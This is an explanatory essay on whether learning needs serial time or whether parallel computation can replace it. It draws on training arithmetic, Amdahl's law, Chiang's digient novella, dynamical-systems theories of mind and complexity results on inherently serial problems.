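# Does Learning Need Time? Whether Parallel Computation Can Replace the Serial Duration of Learning

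## What "the duration of learning" can mean

The duration of learning is the time a person, an animal or a machine takes to acquire an ability. Children take years to learn. Engineers have shortened the process for artificial neural networks largely through parallel computation, in which many processors work on parts of one job at the same time. People disagree about whether a learner loses anything when its learning is shortened this way. The disagreement is harder to settle than it need be because "time" can refer to several quantities, which change together in a human life but can vary independently in a machine.

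A child may learn for twenty years, while a company may train a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) for three months. Estimates of how much language the child meets vary widely. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, gives 2 to 7 million words a year, while *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million words for an average person of college age. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is the fragment of text that a model handles as one unit. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the rule of thumb that an English token is about three quarters of a word. By that rule, V4-Pro trained on roughly 25 trillion words, some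 seventy thousand times the larger human estimate.

The network has had a small fraction of the child's calendar time, but it is far older if age is measured by the amount read. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training data into years of human exposure, assuming 30,000 words a day and one token per word, which gives 821,250 years for a model that read 9 trillion tokens. At the same rate, V4-Pro comes to about three million years. This is subjective time, the amount of experience a learner has had, measured as the time a human would take to live through it. The conversion is crude because, as *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns, people encounter words in rich surroundings, while a language model receives only the text.

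At least five differences between the two learners could matter. The first is wall-clock duration, the seconds, days or years that pass while a system learns. The second is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The third is the amount of experience, and the fourth is its order; the child heard nursery rhymes before lectures. The fifth is the pace of outside feedback, which for the child was the pace at which parents answered, toys broke and friends took offence. To see how these can vary independently, we need to know what a network does while it learns.

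### How a network learns

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong these predictions were. At a single position it is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01.

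A second computation runs backwards through the network and finds, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These numbers together make up the gradient. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a gradient step, and the examples that go into it are a batch. In its plainest form, with w for the weights, B for the number of examples in the batch and η for the size of the shift, a step looks like this:

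w(next) = w(now) − η × (1/B) × [gradient from example 1 + … + gradient from example B]

The formula has a parallel part and a serial part. All the gradients inside the brackets start from the same weights and none depends on the others, so B processors could compute them at the same time. But the next step starts from w(next), which does not exist until this step is over. More processors allow more gradients per step, but step 500 still cannot begin until step 499 has finished.

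Engineers exploit the parallel part through data parallelism. In the simplest arrangement, each chip keeps a full copy of the weights and processes a share of the batch. The chips then combine their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. According to Avesani and colleagues, batches for language models usually contain 1 to 10 million tokens. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million for V4-Pro. If the chips cannot hold the whole batch in memory, they process it in portions, add up the gradients and update the weights only at the end. The step then takes longer but produces the same update, apart from rounding differences.

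Widening a step helps only up to a point. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an account of building an open search system, points out that early in training, when the model is still poor, even a small batch clearly shows which way to move the weights, so a larger one adds little per token. The critical batch size is the size beyond which adding examples saves few further steps. Designers also cannot choose the batch size for speed alone because, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), it governs the statistics of learning as well as how much work can run in parallel.

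In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A thousand complete attempts, called rollouts, can run in parallel, and averaging over them gives a steadier estimate of how to change the model. But the moves within each rollout happen in sequence. A model solving a mathematics problem, for example, writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on those before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) points out that in reinforcement learning generally, more rollouts reduce the noise in the estimate, but each must still run from beginning to end. This kind of training therefore contains two chains, the moves within a rollout and the updates between sets of rollouts.

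### Five quantities that can move separately

Suppose a small network learns to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It goes through 1,000 labelled photographs once, in batches of ten. One chip processes ten photographs a second, so the run takes 100 steps and 100 seconds. Each other row in the table changes one of the five quantities and keeps the rest the same.

| Run | Wall-clock duration | Gradient steps | Photographs | Order | Labels |
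|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 s | 100 | 1,000 | mixed | all ready beforehand |
| Chip twice as fast | 50 s | 100 | 1,000 | mixed | all ready beforehand |
| Batches of 100, same chip | 100 s | 10 | 1,000 | mixed | all ready beforehand |
| Batches of 100, ten chips | 100 s | 100 | 10,000 | mixed | all ready beforehand |
| Ripe ones first | 100 s | 100 | 1,000 | ripe, then unripe | all ready beforehand |
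| A grower labels as the run goes | 100 s | 100 | 1,000 | mixed | ten a second |

The last row looks like the first in everything one could measure from the weights. The difference appears when somebody tries to hurry. A chip twice as fast would have halved the original run, and here it does nothing, because it would spend half its time waiting for the grower. (Nor is the grower the worst case. If the label depended on whether the seeds inside would sprout, no number of growers could bring the answer forward.)

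Real training runs show the same separations, though the quantities seldom change one at a time. Wall-clock duration is the number of steps multiplied by the seconds per step. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists a model with 3 billion weights that read 500 billion tokens in 254,313 steps of about 0.56 seconds each, which took 40 hours on 160 chips. *SHARE* (2026), a project on language models for the social sciences and humanities, trained a model with 4 billion weights on 28 billion tokens, which took 656 hours on eight older chips. The second model is slightly larger and trained for sixteen times as long, but it read only about 6% as many tokens. The longer duration alone doesn't show that it gained more experience, and anyone who claimed it did would have to say what the extra hours added.

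Depth can also vary while experience stays the same. *Project Greenhouse* describes a single pass over 287 billion tokens during which the batch size doubled three times, from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152. The pass would have taken about 1.09 million steps with the smallest batch size throughout and about 137,000 with the largest, so the same text could have required a chain of steps eight times longer. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens with at most 94.4 million per step, which requires at least 350,000 successive steps, however many chips DeepSeek used.

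That figure counts each gradient step as one link. Each step is itself a chain, because a network computes its layers in order. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each step goes through them forwards to make the prediction and backwards to compute the gradient. Counted in layers, the chain has more than 42 million links. The gradient step is a more convenient unit because a training run's designers set the number of steps when they choose the batch size and the amount of data.

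### Work, span and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists distinguish between the work and the span of a computation. The work is the total number of operations, and the span is the number of operations on the longest chain of dependencies, which this discussion calls serial depth. Let T(p) be the time the computation takes on p processors. Then T(1) is the work, and T(∞), the time on an unlimited number of processors, is the span. T(p) can never be less than T(1)/p, because p processors do at most p operations at once, or less than T(∞), because the chain has to run in order. Brent's law gives an upper bound. With good scheduling, and ignoring the time spent on communication, T(p) is at most T(∞) + (T(1) − T(∞))/p.

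In the original tomato run, the work is 1,000 photographs at a tenth of a second each, or 100 seconds. The span is 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, or 10 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to combine the gradients. Work divided by span is 10, so parallel hardware can make this run at most ten times faster, and an eleventh chip would be idle. With batches of 100, the span drops to one second and the run can use a hundred chips. Work and span don't measure whether the network learns as well from ten steps with batches of 100 as from a hundred steps with batches of 10.

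Liu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blank squares can be solved independently, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard one, each blank can be filled in only after others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

Span is a property of a procedure, not of the problem it solves. Adding a million numbers one after another takes a chain of 999,999 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, gives the same total with a chain of 20. So V4-Pro's 350,000 steps are the depth of the procedure DeepSeek used, but they don't show the minimum depth needed to produce an equally capable model. A procedure with a much shorter span exists for some problems but, as far as anyone knows, not for others.

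Amdahl's law turns the same idea into a ceiling. Let f be the fraction of a job that has to run serially. On p processors the speedup is then at most

1 / (f + (1 − f)/p)

and as p grows without limit this approaches 1/f. The University of Virginia's *Parallel Performance Analysis*, a teaching page, works it out for a program of which 5% is serial. Eight processors make it at most 5.92 times faster. A thousand would make it about 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors makes it more than 20 times faster. The law takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, whose original paper contains no equation at all. Amdahl (1967) observed that the housekeeping of data accounted for about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, guessed that special-purpose machines might halve that share but hardly cut it to a third, and concluded that this overhead alone would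 hold parallel machines to five to seven times the sequential rate.

Amdahl's ceiling applies to a job of fixed size. If the job grows with the machine, Gustafson's law applies instead. It says that p processors do f + (1 − f)p times as much work as one would in the same time, where f is now the serial share of a fixed running time. With a 5% serial share and a thousand processors, that is about 950 times as much. Applied to learning, Amdahl's law limits how much sooner the same education could be over, while Gustafson's law gives how much more education fits into the same three months. The growth of training data mostly shows that more education can fit into a given time, so it is weak evidence about how much sooner the same education could be over. Both laws are about adding processors, whereas a single processor that runs twice as fast halves the time for the whole job, including the serial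 part.

### Three claims about time

The strong claim holds that wall-clock duration is itself a cause of intelligence. In Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a novella about people who raise software creatures, a character concludes that the common sense gained from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to make. On this view, the second row of the tomato table describes a worse education than the first, or would if the subject were rich enough for years to matter. If the claim is true, any speedup changes the result, whether it comes from wider batches or from faster chips that preserve every experience and every update.

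According to the middle claim, learning needs a minimum serial depth, however fast each step runs. The claim allows parallel computation to replace some successive updates, but holds that below some number of them, no quantity of processors or data would produce the same ability. A faster chip can still shorten learning, because the minimum is in steps rather than hours. A chain of 350,000 steps lasts about two days at half a second a step, but would last about a third of a second at a millionth of a second a step.

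According to the weak claim, learning is slow only where its feedback comes from processes that cannot be sped up. If all the answers are already recorded, no part of learning has to take long. A faster chip can reduce the time, and so can a shorter chain of sequential steps, given enough processors. But a learner cannot be hurried if its next lesson depends on how a crop, a patient or a friendship turns out. Even if it watches a thousand fields at once, it has to wait through ten harvests to see ten in succession.

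The amount and order of experience are separate from all three senses, though both can be mistaken for time in a careless comparison. If a laboratory stops one run after a week and another after a month, the longer run has normally taken more steps and also processed more text, and either could explain its advantage. Similarly, over twenty years the child had more days, more successive corrections and more replies from other people, in an unshuffled order. Comparing the child with a network that differs in all of these cannot show which ones produced the learning.

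## Arguments that a mind needs lived time, and the replies

The plainest argument for the strong claim comes from fiction. In Chiang's novella, a company called Blue Gamma sells "digients", software creatures that start out knowing almost nothing and have to learn the way young animals do. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains them, adopts one called Jax when the company closes, and raises him for years. She later offers the digients to a maker of household robots as the starting point for a superhuman intelligence. The firm isn't interested, and one of its researchers objects that she is in effect asking it to put a few teenagers through school. Ana then concludes that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to make, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible", so nobody can put together an equivalent set of rules of thumb in less time.

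Chiang holds a version of this view. In a talk to a Santa Fe Institute working group, he claimed that life experience is incompressible. He also made a more important claim, that a learner gets something from dealing with intelligent beings that it cannot get from unintelligent ones.

### What follows if experience cannot be compressed

In mathematics, a string of symbols is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. The length of the shortest program that prints a string x is its complexity, K(x). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Nearly all strings are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs to print the rest.

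The definition of incompressibility does not involve time. If a computer reads an incompressible file in one second, a computer twice as fast reads it in half a second. (Logical depth does involve time, because it concerns how long a short program takes to print its output, but it is a different property.) Suppose we had a recording of everything a digient met in its first twenty years, and that leaving out any second of it would do damage. A machine that ran the digient a hundred times faster would take it through the whole recording in 73 days. Ana needs the further premise that the experience cannot reach the learner any faster than it did the first time.

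It is also doubtful that experience is incompressible in the mathematical sense. Much of it is repetitive, since one breakfast is much like another, and Ana wants the rules of thumb that experience teaches, not a full record of it. Perhaps she means only that no shorter course of experience would lead to the same rules. That may well be true, but it would only tell us how much experience is needed, and would leave open how quickly a mind could go through it.

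The missing premise is in the story's details. A new digient needs a few months of subjective time to learn to see, to move its limbs and to know what solid objects do. Blue Gamma runs it through this stage in about a week in a "hothouse", a high-speed simulation. The trainers switch it to real time when it is ready for language and company, because from then on it learns from people, who can only talk at normal speed. Even then, Blue Gamma saves time by speeding up the digients' equivalent of sleep and passing them between trainers in America, Australia and England, so that lessons continue round the clock. Wall-clock time shrinks in the story wherever no human is involved. The novella therefore illustrates the weak claim better than the strong one, because the human teacher is the process that nobody can speed up.

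Ana does suggest a way round this. Once there are enough digients to live without people, she tells the robot makers, a whole society of them could run at hothouse speed and perhaps produce a genius. She has little confidence in the pitch, and soon reflects that digients left alone in a hothouse won't become productive individuals. Chiang's claim that learners need intelligent company would explain why, but it doesn't require learning to take twenty years, because the company could be fast as well as intelligent. The first generation would still need human teachers, and we can't tell from a story whether the second would.

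Recorded teachers are the other obvious way around the problem, but a recording holds only the replies to what its first learner did. If a second learner asks a different question, the recording has no answer, and somebody has to give one at human speed. The force of the weak claim depends heavily on how much of common sense has to be learned by asking one's own questions, which is an empirical matter.

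The publisher's description of Chiang's book quotes Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed in 1950 that engineers build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. In the quoted passage, Turing considers giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and then teaching it. The schooling in the novella is close to that proposal, but Turing sets no minimum length for it in the passage, and Chiang added the twenty years.

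Ana's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because she grants that anyone can take a snapshot of a grown digient and copy it without limit. Raising the first one takes twenty years, but making a second takes only as long as copying a file. Spread over a million copies, the twenty years come to about ten and a half minutes each. A lineage of digients therefore needs the twenty years only once, whereas every person has to grow up individually. Ana draws a moral conclusion from this rather than an economic one. She argues that every copy would remember a whole life, including its disappointments, and would deserve respect for it, which a firm that wants products cannot give.

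Chiang has since also questioned whether minds are comparable to programs at all. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he said that computers consist of software running on hardware, whereas biological systems have no such division. If he is right, nobody can copy a brain or run it at another speed as they can a program, and people may be unable to shorten their twenty years. This doesn't support the strong claim about machines, because they do have the division. He also told Crockett that nobody knows how to build a machine that could imagine another person's feelings, as parents ask their children to do. But this concerns what the machine lacks from the start, and a longer upbringing wouldn't obviously supply it.

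### Minds that have to keep time

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port reached a claim about time from the study of movement and perception. In "It's About Time", a chapter from 1995, they argued that standard models of the mind leave out something essential. Those models treat thinking as computation, a series of discrete steps that turn one set of symbols into another. Van Gelder and Port thought a mind was better understood as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change together according to a rule. In its usual form the rule is a differential equation,

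dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x is the state of the system, u is whatever comes in from the body and the world, and f gives the rate at which the state changes.

J. A. S. Kelso's experiments on finger movement are a standard example. People wag their two index fingers in time with a metronome. At low speeds they can move the fingers either in step or in opposition. When the metronome passes a certain rate, one pattern suddenly replaces the other without anyone deciding to switch. The speed of the movement is enough to explain the change, without any stored instruction. *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (Port, 2002) traces the dynamical approach partly to similar work on limb movement and partly to the equations that describe single nerve cells.

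The argument rests on the premise that "cognitive processes always unfold in real time". In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf considers two things this could mean. One is that the mind, like time, is continuous. It passes through a new state at every instant, so a model that moves in steps must miss most of them. Weiskopf replies that a physical change is not necessarily a mental one. In a fraction of a second, transmitter molecules drift slightly across a synapse and muscle fibres shorten imperceptibly, but the person's thought may not have changed. Van Gelder and Port assume that it has, which is what they need to show. They point to tennis, where the player seems to need inner states as finely graded as the events on court. Weiskopf sees no reason to think so, since the player needs to make only the distinctions that playing well requires, and discarding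 information is as important to a mind as collecting it.

The premise could also mean that the duration of mental processes always matters to how well the system works. Weiskopf accepts that duration matters to the organism, since a listener who takes too long over one sentence will miss the next. But he denies that duration therefore belongs in the definition of a mental process. He borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Even if every possible being took exactly the same time to divide 256 by 16, that time would not be part of what the division is. In a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, time is only the order of the states, so it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in state 209.

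Someone who models the mind as a computation can add durations afterwards by assigning a number of milliseconds to each basic operation. Dynamicists complain that such numbers can be set to fit anything. Weiskopf answers that one of their own leading examples, a model of decision-making called Decision Field Theory, contains a similar number, the time a person spends comparing one pair of expected outcomes, and that its developers also chose it to fit the data. The psychologist Allen Newell used durations more productively. He combined the time a neuron takes to act with the speed at which people perform simple acts to limit how many operations can follow one another in such an act. If an operation took ten milliseconds and an act took one second, the limit would be a hundred operations. Newell's constraint therefore limits the serial depth of a single act, but it doesn't limit the serial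 depth of an education.

The reply to the second meaning can go further than Weiskopf takes it, because the dynamicists' own mathematics allows for a change of speed. Suppose x(t) is a solution of the equation above, and let y(t) = x(kt), which is the same history played k times faster. Then

dy/dt = k f(y, u(kt))

so y goes through exactly the same states in the same order, provided that the inputs also arrive k times faster. If Kelso could speed up the metronome and everything in the subject's body by the same factor, the fingers would keep their old pattern. Speeding up the metronome alone makes them switch. Behaviour therefore depends on the ratio between the speed of the system and the speed of what it deals with. That is a real dependence on time, and a robot whose controller runs too slowly will fall over because of it, but it sets no absolute number of seconds.

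The dynamicists' argument also concerns performance more than learning. A tennis player has to return the ball within a second or so, but that doesn't settle whether learning to do it must take ten years or ten days. In a later defence of the dynamical hypothesis, van Gelder concluded only that cognitive systems may well be dynamical systems and that long empirical work would have to decide. The two sides may be less opposed than they sound, because every computational system is also a dynamical system, as the annotated reading list *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* points out. Network training is an example of both. Its state is the weights, and a rule determines how they change, but the t in that rule is the number of steps, not elapsed time.

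### Running a learner slowly, or not at all

That fact about training yields the most direct argument against the strong claim. Let F stand for a gradient step, with w(n) for the weights, b(n) for the batch and r(n) for any random numbers the program uses:

w(n+1) = F(w(n), b(n), r(n))

Two runs that start from the same weights and receive the same batches and random numbers will have the same weights after the first step, and therefore after every later step. The length of a step in seconds is not an input to the update function F, so it doesn't affect the result. An engineer can run the program at half speed, or stop it after step 500, leave the saved state on a disk for a year and resume at step 501, and the final weights will be exactly the same. The saved state has to include everything F uses, such as the running averages that most training programs keep.

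This is a proof, so one can only dispute its assumptions. It assumes that the program is deterministic, but large training runs often aren't quite deterministic. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the last digit of the sum. These small differences can grow over many steps. But two runs at the same speed also differ in this way, so the extra hours don't cause the difference.

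The important assumption is that the batches are the same. This holds if the data are on a disk, but not if the program reads live web pages, waits for people to rate its answers or drives a robot, because a slower program then receives different data. Seconds matter in those cases, but only because they change b(n), the data the learner learns from. Someone who defends the strong claim by appealing only to such cases is therefore defending the weak claim.

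Suspending one of Chiang's digients leaves its mind unchanged. When a vandal threatens to copy Jax, Ana suspends him in the middle of a sentence, and he finishes it when she restarts him in a robot body. Another digient, Tibo, is suspended by his owner for a month. When he returns, he insists that an outing from the previous month took place yesterday, and he is unhappy when his friends convince him otherwise. The suspension harms Tibo only by putting him out of step with friends who kept running.

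A defender of the strong claim could still say that the slow learner has something the fast one lacks, even though their weights are identical. But the two networks would give the same answers to every question, given the same inputs and random numbers, so the extra thing could not affect anything the slow learner did. A person might care about it for other reasons, but it would be odd to call it intelligence.

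Brains are a harder case because nobody can pause one, and much of a brain's chemistry runs at its own rates, so slowing down one part would change the result. The argument from clock speed applies to a simulated brain in which everything slows down together, but it doesn't settle which slow processes in a living brain contribute to learning.

### Thirty years in 140 days

If seconds don't matter in themselves, how far could a human upbringing shrink? Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"*, worked through an estimate. He started from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the world, which puts the brain's activity at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so growing up costs

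10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra called these "30 subjective years", which a simulation at ten times normal speed would get through in three.

Byrnes then estimated the speed from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, the 10²⁴ FLOP for a childhood would take 140 days, and the learner would live through about 80 seconds of experience in every real second. That amount of computation is no longer remarkable. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times as much, counting the usual six operations per active weight per token.

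The 140-day estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Byrnes assumed, for the sake of the exercise, that researchers would discover the brain's learning method and that it would be quite unlike today's neural networks. Cotra's central estimate multiplied the computation by a thousand to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, which would turn 140 days into more than 380 years on the same hardware. Byrnes expected the factor to fall well below one after a few years of engineering, since a program that uses the brain's method directly needn't imitate every neuron. He notes that his estimate also requires the new method to run in parallel at least as well as AlphaStar did. Because AlphaStar learned from many games at once and a child learns from a single life, applying AlphaStar's speed to the brain's method assumes either that the computation within one brain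 can be divided up just as well, or that learning from many lives in parallel can replace learning from one long life.

Communication between chips is an obstacle to the first of these. By one comparison that Byrnes cites, the best supercomputers of 2015 could not quite pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain in real time, in which case training might take decades. Byrnes thought this too pessimistic. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most connections would begin and end on the same chip. He estimated that traffic between chips would be around a thousandth of the total, though he warned that this figure was very uncertain. He also argued that the brain's method must already be extremely parallel, because neurons are so slow. Silicon is roughly ten million times faster, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than nature at dividing up the work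 and still run a brain at a hundred times its normal speed.

Byrnes considers the possibility that data is the bottleneck instead, because a mind can develop only by controlling a robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling real objects and chatting with people. Even ten thousand hours would take over a year without a break, and infinitely fast computers would not shorten that. He thinks such a requirement is highly unlikely, and expects that nearly all the learning would come from books, videos and virtual environments, which can all run fast, with a little real-world practice at the end. Neither his position nor Chiang's depends on the claim that a mind can develop only through real-time experience. They disagree about how much of an education has to come from live company. Language models have learned so much from existing text that they support Byrnes's view as far as language goes,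 but they are weaker evidence about the judgement that Ana hoped to give Jax.

### Ten copies and one childhood

In the comments under the post, the independent writer Gwern Branwen replied to Byrnes that the speed of one copy of a learner hardly matters if thousands of copies can learn side by side. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a moderate pace. Branwen added that harder and more varied tasks allow larger batches before extra examples stop helping, so a general intelligence might be able to use almost any amount of parallel hardware.

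Byrnes turned this into a question about ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme on baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can somebody then combine what all ten have learned into a single model that is no worse than one that did the ten things one after another? He guessed that a machine learning engineer would say the field has been doing this forever. He imagined a biologist replying that brains did not evolve to merge, that there is every reason to think they can't, and that the whole idea is science fiction. Byrnes used the biologist's view in the post as the worst case for his estimate, but when Branwen attacked it, he said that he disagreed with it too.

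Branwen objects that the biologist begs the question. Animals cannot split and merge, whether or not their way of learning would permit it, so their never doing so is no evidence either way. There is also reason to expect parallel experience to help in general, because it makes the estimate of how to improve less noisy, as extra rollouts do. Branwen imagines someone facing a maze of swinging blades and acid mists, who would surely rather watch many other people run through it first than learn by going in alone. Similarly, AlphaZero improves by learning from the results of a search that evaluates positions better than the network can unaided, and Branwen asks what it would gain by ignoring those results in favour of small steps of its own.

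All this supports the view that extra parallel experience is useful, which Byrnes accepted, but it doesn't show that parallel experience can replace serial experience. Another commenter urged caution because the brain seems to learn quickly from one example at a time, and nobody knows how. If the brain's estimates are already less noisy than a network's, averaging over many copies would help it less.

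Byrnes's answer lay between the engineer's and the biologist's. He thought some things have to be learned in order. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before nonabelian cohomology, a branch of advanced algebra, so ten copies cannot usefully start on all three at once. He was cautiously optimistic that copies studying very different subjects could pool their learning if they merged and split again often enough. But he did not know whether that would cut thirty subjective years to fifteen, five or two, and Branwen offered no figure either. If the number of copies were unlimited, those figures would imply, by Amdahl's law, that a half, a sixth or a fifteenth of an upbringing is serial.

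The algebra example doesn't favour any of the three. It shows that a learner must finish one stage before the next is of use, but not how long a stage has to be. A child may spend months on multiplication, but much of that is practice on separate problems, which ten copies of the learner could divide among themselves. The order of the subjects fixes the number of stages, but the thirty years could shrink a great deal without the learner skipping any of them.

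## What theory proves about learning in parallel

Whether more processors can shorten a long chain of steps is partly a mathematical question. Computer scientists have studied it for decades, mostly for calculation rather than learning, and many of their results depend on an unproven assumption.

### Problems that seem to have no shortcut

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Many processors working in parallel can solve some of these problems far faster, and the class TC contains the ones that speed up most. Its definition uses circuits of simple gates, each of which computes AND, OR, NOT or the majority of its inputs from earlier gates. A problem is in TC if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and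 a depth, or number of layers, that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log n)² has about 400 layers, while a machine that handled the bits one after another would take a million steps.

Everything in TC is also in P. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. Most complexity theorists believe that P contains such problems, but nobody has proved that it contains one. The best evidence comes from P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P to run in parallel. Every problem in P translates easily into each of them, so a shallow circuit for any one would give shallow circuits for all of P. The standard example is finding the final output of a wiring diagram of gates, given its starting values. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Researchers know many P-complete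 problems and haven't found a shallow circuit for any of them.

A cellular automaton called Rule 110 shows how simple such a problem can be. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. In the next row, a cell is 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
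```

Suppose we have a long first row and want to find the value of one cell a million rows below it. Processors can compute all the cells in a row at once, because each cell depends only on the row above. But they seem to have to compute the rows one after another.

Some automata do have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Two rows later, its value depends in the same way on the cells two places to either side in the original row, four rows later on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps cover a million rows.

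Nobody expects to find anything similar for Rule 110, which can carry out any computation given a suitable first row. According to *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026), a preprint on computation and physical time, Neary and Woods proved that predicting a cell of Rule 110 is P-complete. A shallow circuit for this prediction problem would therefore give one for every problem in P.

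This still leaves room for some speedup. The value of a cell ten rows further down depends on only 21 cells, so a table with about two million entries gives it in a single look-up. If every cell has its own processor, they can all use the table at once, which cuts a million rounds to 100,000. Jumps of twenty rows would need a table with 2.2 trillion entries, and jumps of a hundred rows would need more entries than there are atoms in the Sun. Parallel width can replace serial depth here, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the jump. P-completeness also wouldn't rule out a cleverer method that took only the square root of the number of rounds, a thousand instead of a million, because a square root grows faster than any power of a logarithm.

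P-completeness also describes the worst case over all first rows, whereas people usually care about typical ones. And there may be a shortcut for predicting roughly what a system will do even when there is none for predicting every detail. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found ways to group the cells of Rule 110 into blocks whose large-scale behaviour is predictable, although the individual cells are not.

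### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues applied these ideas to machine learning in their Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems move, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. One of their arguments is that such problems resemble known P-complete ones. Colliding idealised billiard balls can simulate any computer, so an exact method for predicting colliding objects in general would also have to predict what any computer does. A mathematical word problem resembles a wiring diagram because each quantity is calculated from earlier ones.

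The hypothesis matters for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at once, in a fixed number of layers. If it has 96 layers, it does 96 successive stages of work, however long the problem is. Theorists have shown that a single pass through such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC in which depth doesn't grow with the input. Even tracking five cups through a list of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰. The best method known combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so its depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

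Such limits describe what happens as problems grow without bound, and they may matter only for very large ones. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 96 layers could handle any list of shuffles that anyone could write down. Rule 110 is a more serious obstacle, because a 96-layer network that needed one layer for every ten rows would run out of layers before row 1,000.

Chain of thought removes the limit by having the model write intermediate steps before it answers. Each token goes through all the layers and then becomes part of the input for the next. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers that writes 32,768 tokens performs 3,145,728 successive layer computations. If the number of tokens may grow as a power of the problem's size, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P. As experimental support, Liu and colleagues cite results by Aggarwal and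 Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, where one long chain of reasoning gave better answers than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens.

Some procedures take many steps without gaining depth in this way. A diffusion model produces an image, or sometimes text, by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole procedure can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited steps. The steps all approach one fixed target, and the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so some fixed number of steps gets close enough to read off the right answer. Running a fixed-depth network a fixed number of times still gives a computation of fixed depth. This is consistent with practice, where the quality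 of generated images stops improving after about 300 steps. The theorem assumes that the network has learned to remove noise well and that the space of possible answers doesn't gain dimensions as problems grow. It also shows only that an equivalent shallow circuit exists, and finding one might take exponentially long.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the belief that TC and P differ. They also acknowledge that it applies to problems in general, so a parallel method might still handle nearly every instance that comes up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. But approximation doesn't always help. They constructed a decision problem in which an agent chooses between two circuits and earns more the further the value "true" travels up through the chosen circuit's gates. Estimating that distance even to within a constant factor is P-complete,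 so if TC and P differ, no parallel rule can choose well in every case. However, this problem wouldn't come up outside a proof, and the result doesn't show how often useful approximations fail.

### Needing steps to act and needing steps to learn

All of these results are about networks that have finished learning. Liu and colleagues write that they tried to extend the theory to training, but they neither found an existing theorem nor proved one. They expect somebody to succeed. For now, showing that a task takes many serial steps to perform doesn't show that it takes many to learn.

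Rule 110 is easy to learn. In a random row of a thousand cells, each of the eight possible neighbourhoods appears about 125 times. A learner that sees this row and the next one can compare all the cells at once and recover the whole rule in a single round, though applying the rule a million times may then take a million rounds.

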